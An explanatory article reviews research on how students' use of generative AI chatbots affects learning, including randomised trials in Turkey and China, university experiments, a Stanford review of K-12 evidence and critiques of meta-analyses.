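Students who have a model do their homework lose the practice, however good its answer is. The best-known experiment on this is a randomised trial with nearly a thousand pupils in mathematics lessons at a Turkish high school, reported in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2025). Some pupils practised with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot, some with a version that gave hints instead of answers, and some with only their usual materials.

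Compared with pupils who had no AI, those with the ordinary chatbot scored 48% higher on the practice problems but 17% lower on an exam taken without it. Those with the hint-giving version scored 127% higher in practice and about the same on the exam. This difference between the two versions suggests that what the chatbot does matters more than whether pupils have one. But the ordinary chatbot answered only about half the problems correctly, so its wrong answers may have caused some of the drop in exam scores.

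A much larger study found a similar pattern outside the classroom. Slashdot's *AI Boosted Homework Scores, Then Exam Scores Dropped* (2026) quotes The Economist's August report on research by David Stromberg, Victor Lei and Wu Yanhui, who followed 27,000 Chinese pupils aged 12 to 18. After six months, homework scores had risen by 18% among pupils who used AI, and their average time per assignment had fallen from 64 minutes to 45. In exams, they scored 20% below classmates who didn't use it.

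Losing 19 minutes of practice on every assignment could plausibly lower exam scores, but the study wasn't a randomised trial. About 80% of the pupils used AI and the other 20% served as the comparison group, so the two groups may have differed in motivation or ability from the start. The fall from take-home to supervised scores at Brown is similarly ambiguous. It shows that students couldn't reproduce their earlier work, but not that they learned less because they used AI.

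University students also benefited in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), in which 211 undergraduates took part in two sessions about a week apart. Those with access to ChatGPT learned more, and a smaller gain remained after they lost access. They used ChatGPT mostly to explain concepts. They spent as long learning as the other group, but less of that time writing and more of it reading and searching for information. This may help explain why the results differ from those for the pupils in China, who saved time on their assignments. The outcomes included essays, so the experiment is weaker evidence about problem sheets.

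A model can also have students work through their own mistakes. In *Turning Errors into Successes* (2026), one group had a tutor that responded to mistakes with questions, while other groups got only explanations. The tutor led students to a correct answer after 131 of their 206 errors. On later questions about the skills they had practised, these students scored nine percentage points higher than those who got only explanations. They did no better on other questions, and the nine-point difference was only just statistically significant, so the advantage may be small.

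### What the Stanford review found

The results of these experiments depend a good deal on how students used the model, and a wider review found a similar pattern. The November edition of Stanford SCALE's *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (2026) covers 52 papers that can test cause and effect, up from 20 in the March edition. The reviewers found them among 1,686 papers, according to *Is AI Good or Bad for Learning?* (Schwartz, 2026). Students generally learned more when AI gave them explanations or practice than when it did the work for them, but neither kind of use helped consistently.

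The review is about schools, and it warns against applying the findings even to American schools in general. It is still relevant to universities because much of the research available in March had studied people over 18. The earlier edition, from March, *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues, 2026), found clear gains while students had access to AI and mixed results once they worked without it. Many of the experiments were short, some lasting only 20 minutes, so they couldn't show how using a chatbot for a whole degree affects a student.

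The economist David Deming has read more than 75 studies on AI and learning, most of them randomised trials. In *The education of an AI skeptic* (Deming, 2026), he writes that the few good studies he could find in January clearly showed that AI without guidelines or guardrails harmed learning, but that newer ones give him some cause for optimism. Meltzer (2026), in *AI-generated lesson plans save teachers time. Just don’t let the kids know*, is more cautious, reporting better evidence that AI helps teachers than that students learn more.

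Some recent meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies, report far more favourable averages than this, but Sawchuk (2026), in *The Research on AI in Education Is a Mess*, reports on a review that found fatal flaws in them. If students still have the chatbot during the final test, a higher score may show only that the chatbot can answer the questions, and combining many such studies doesn't remove this problem.
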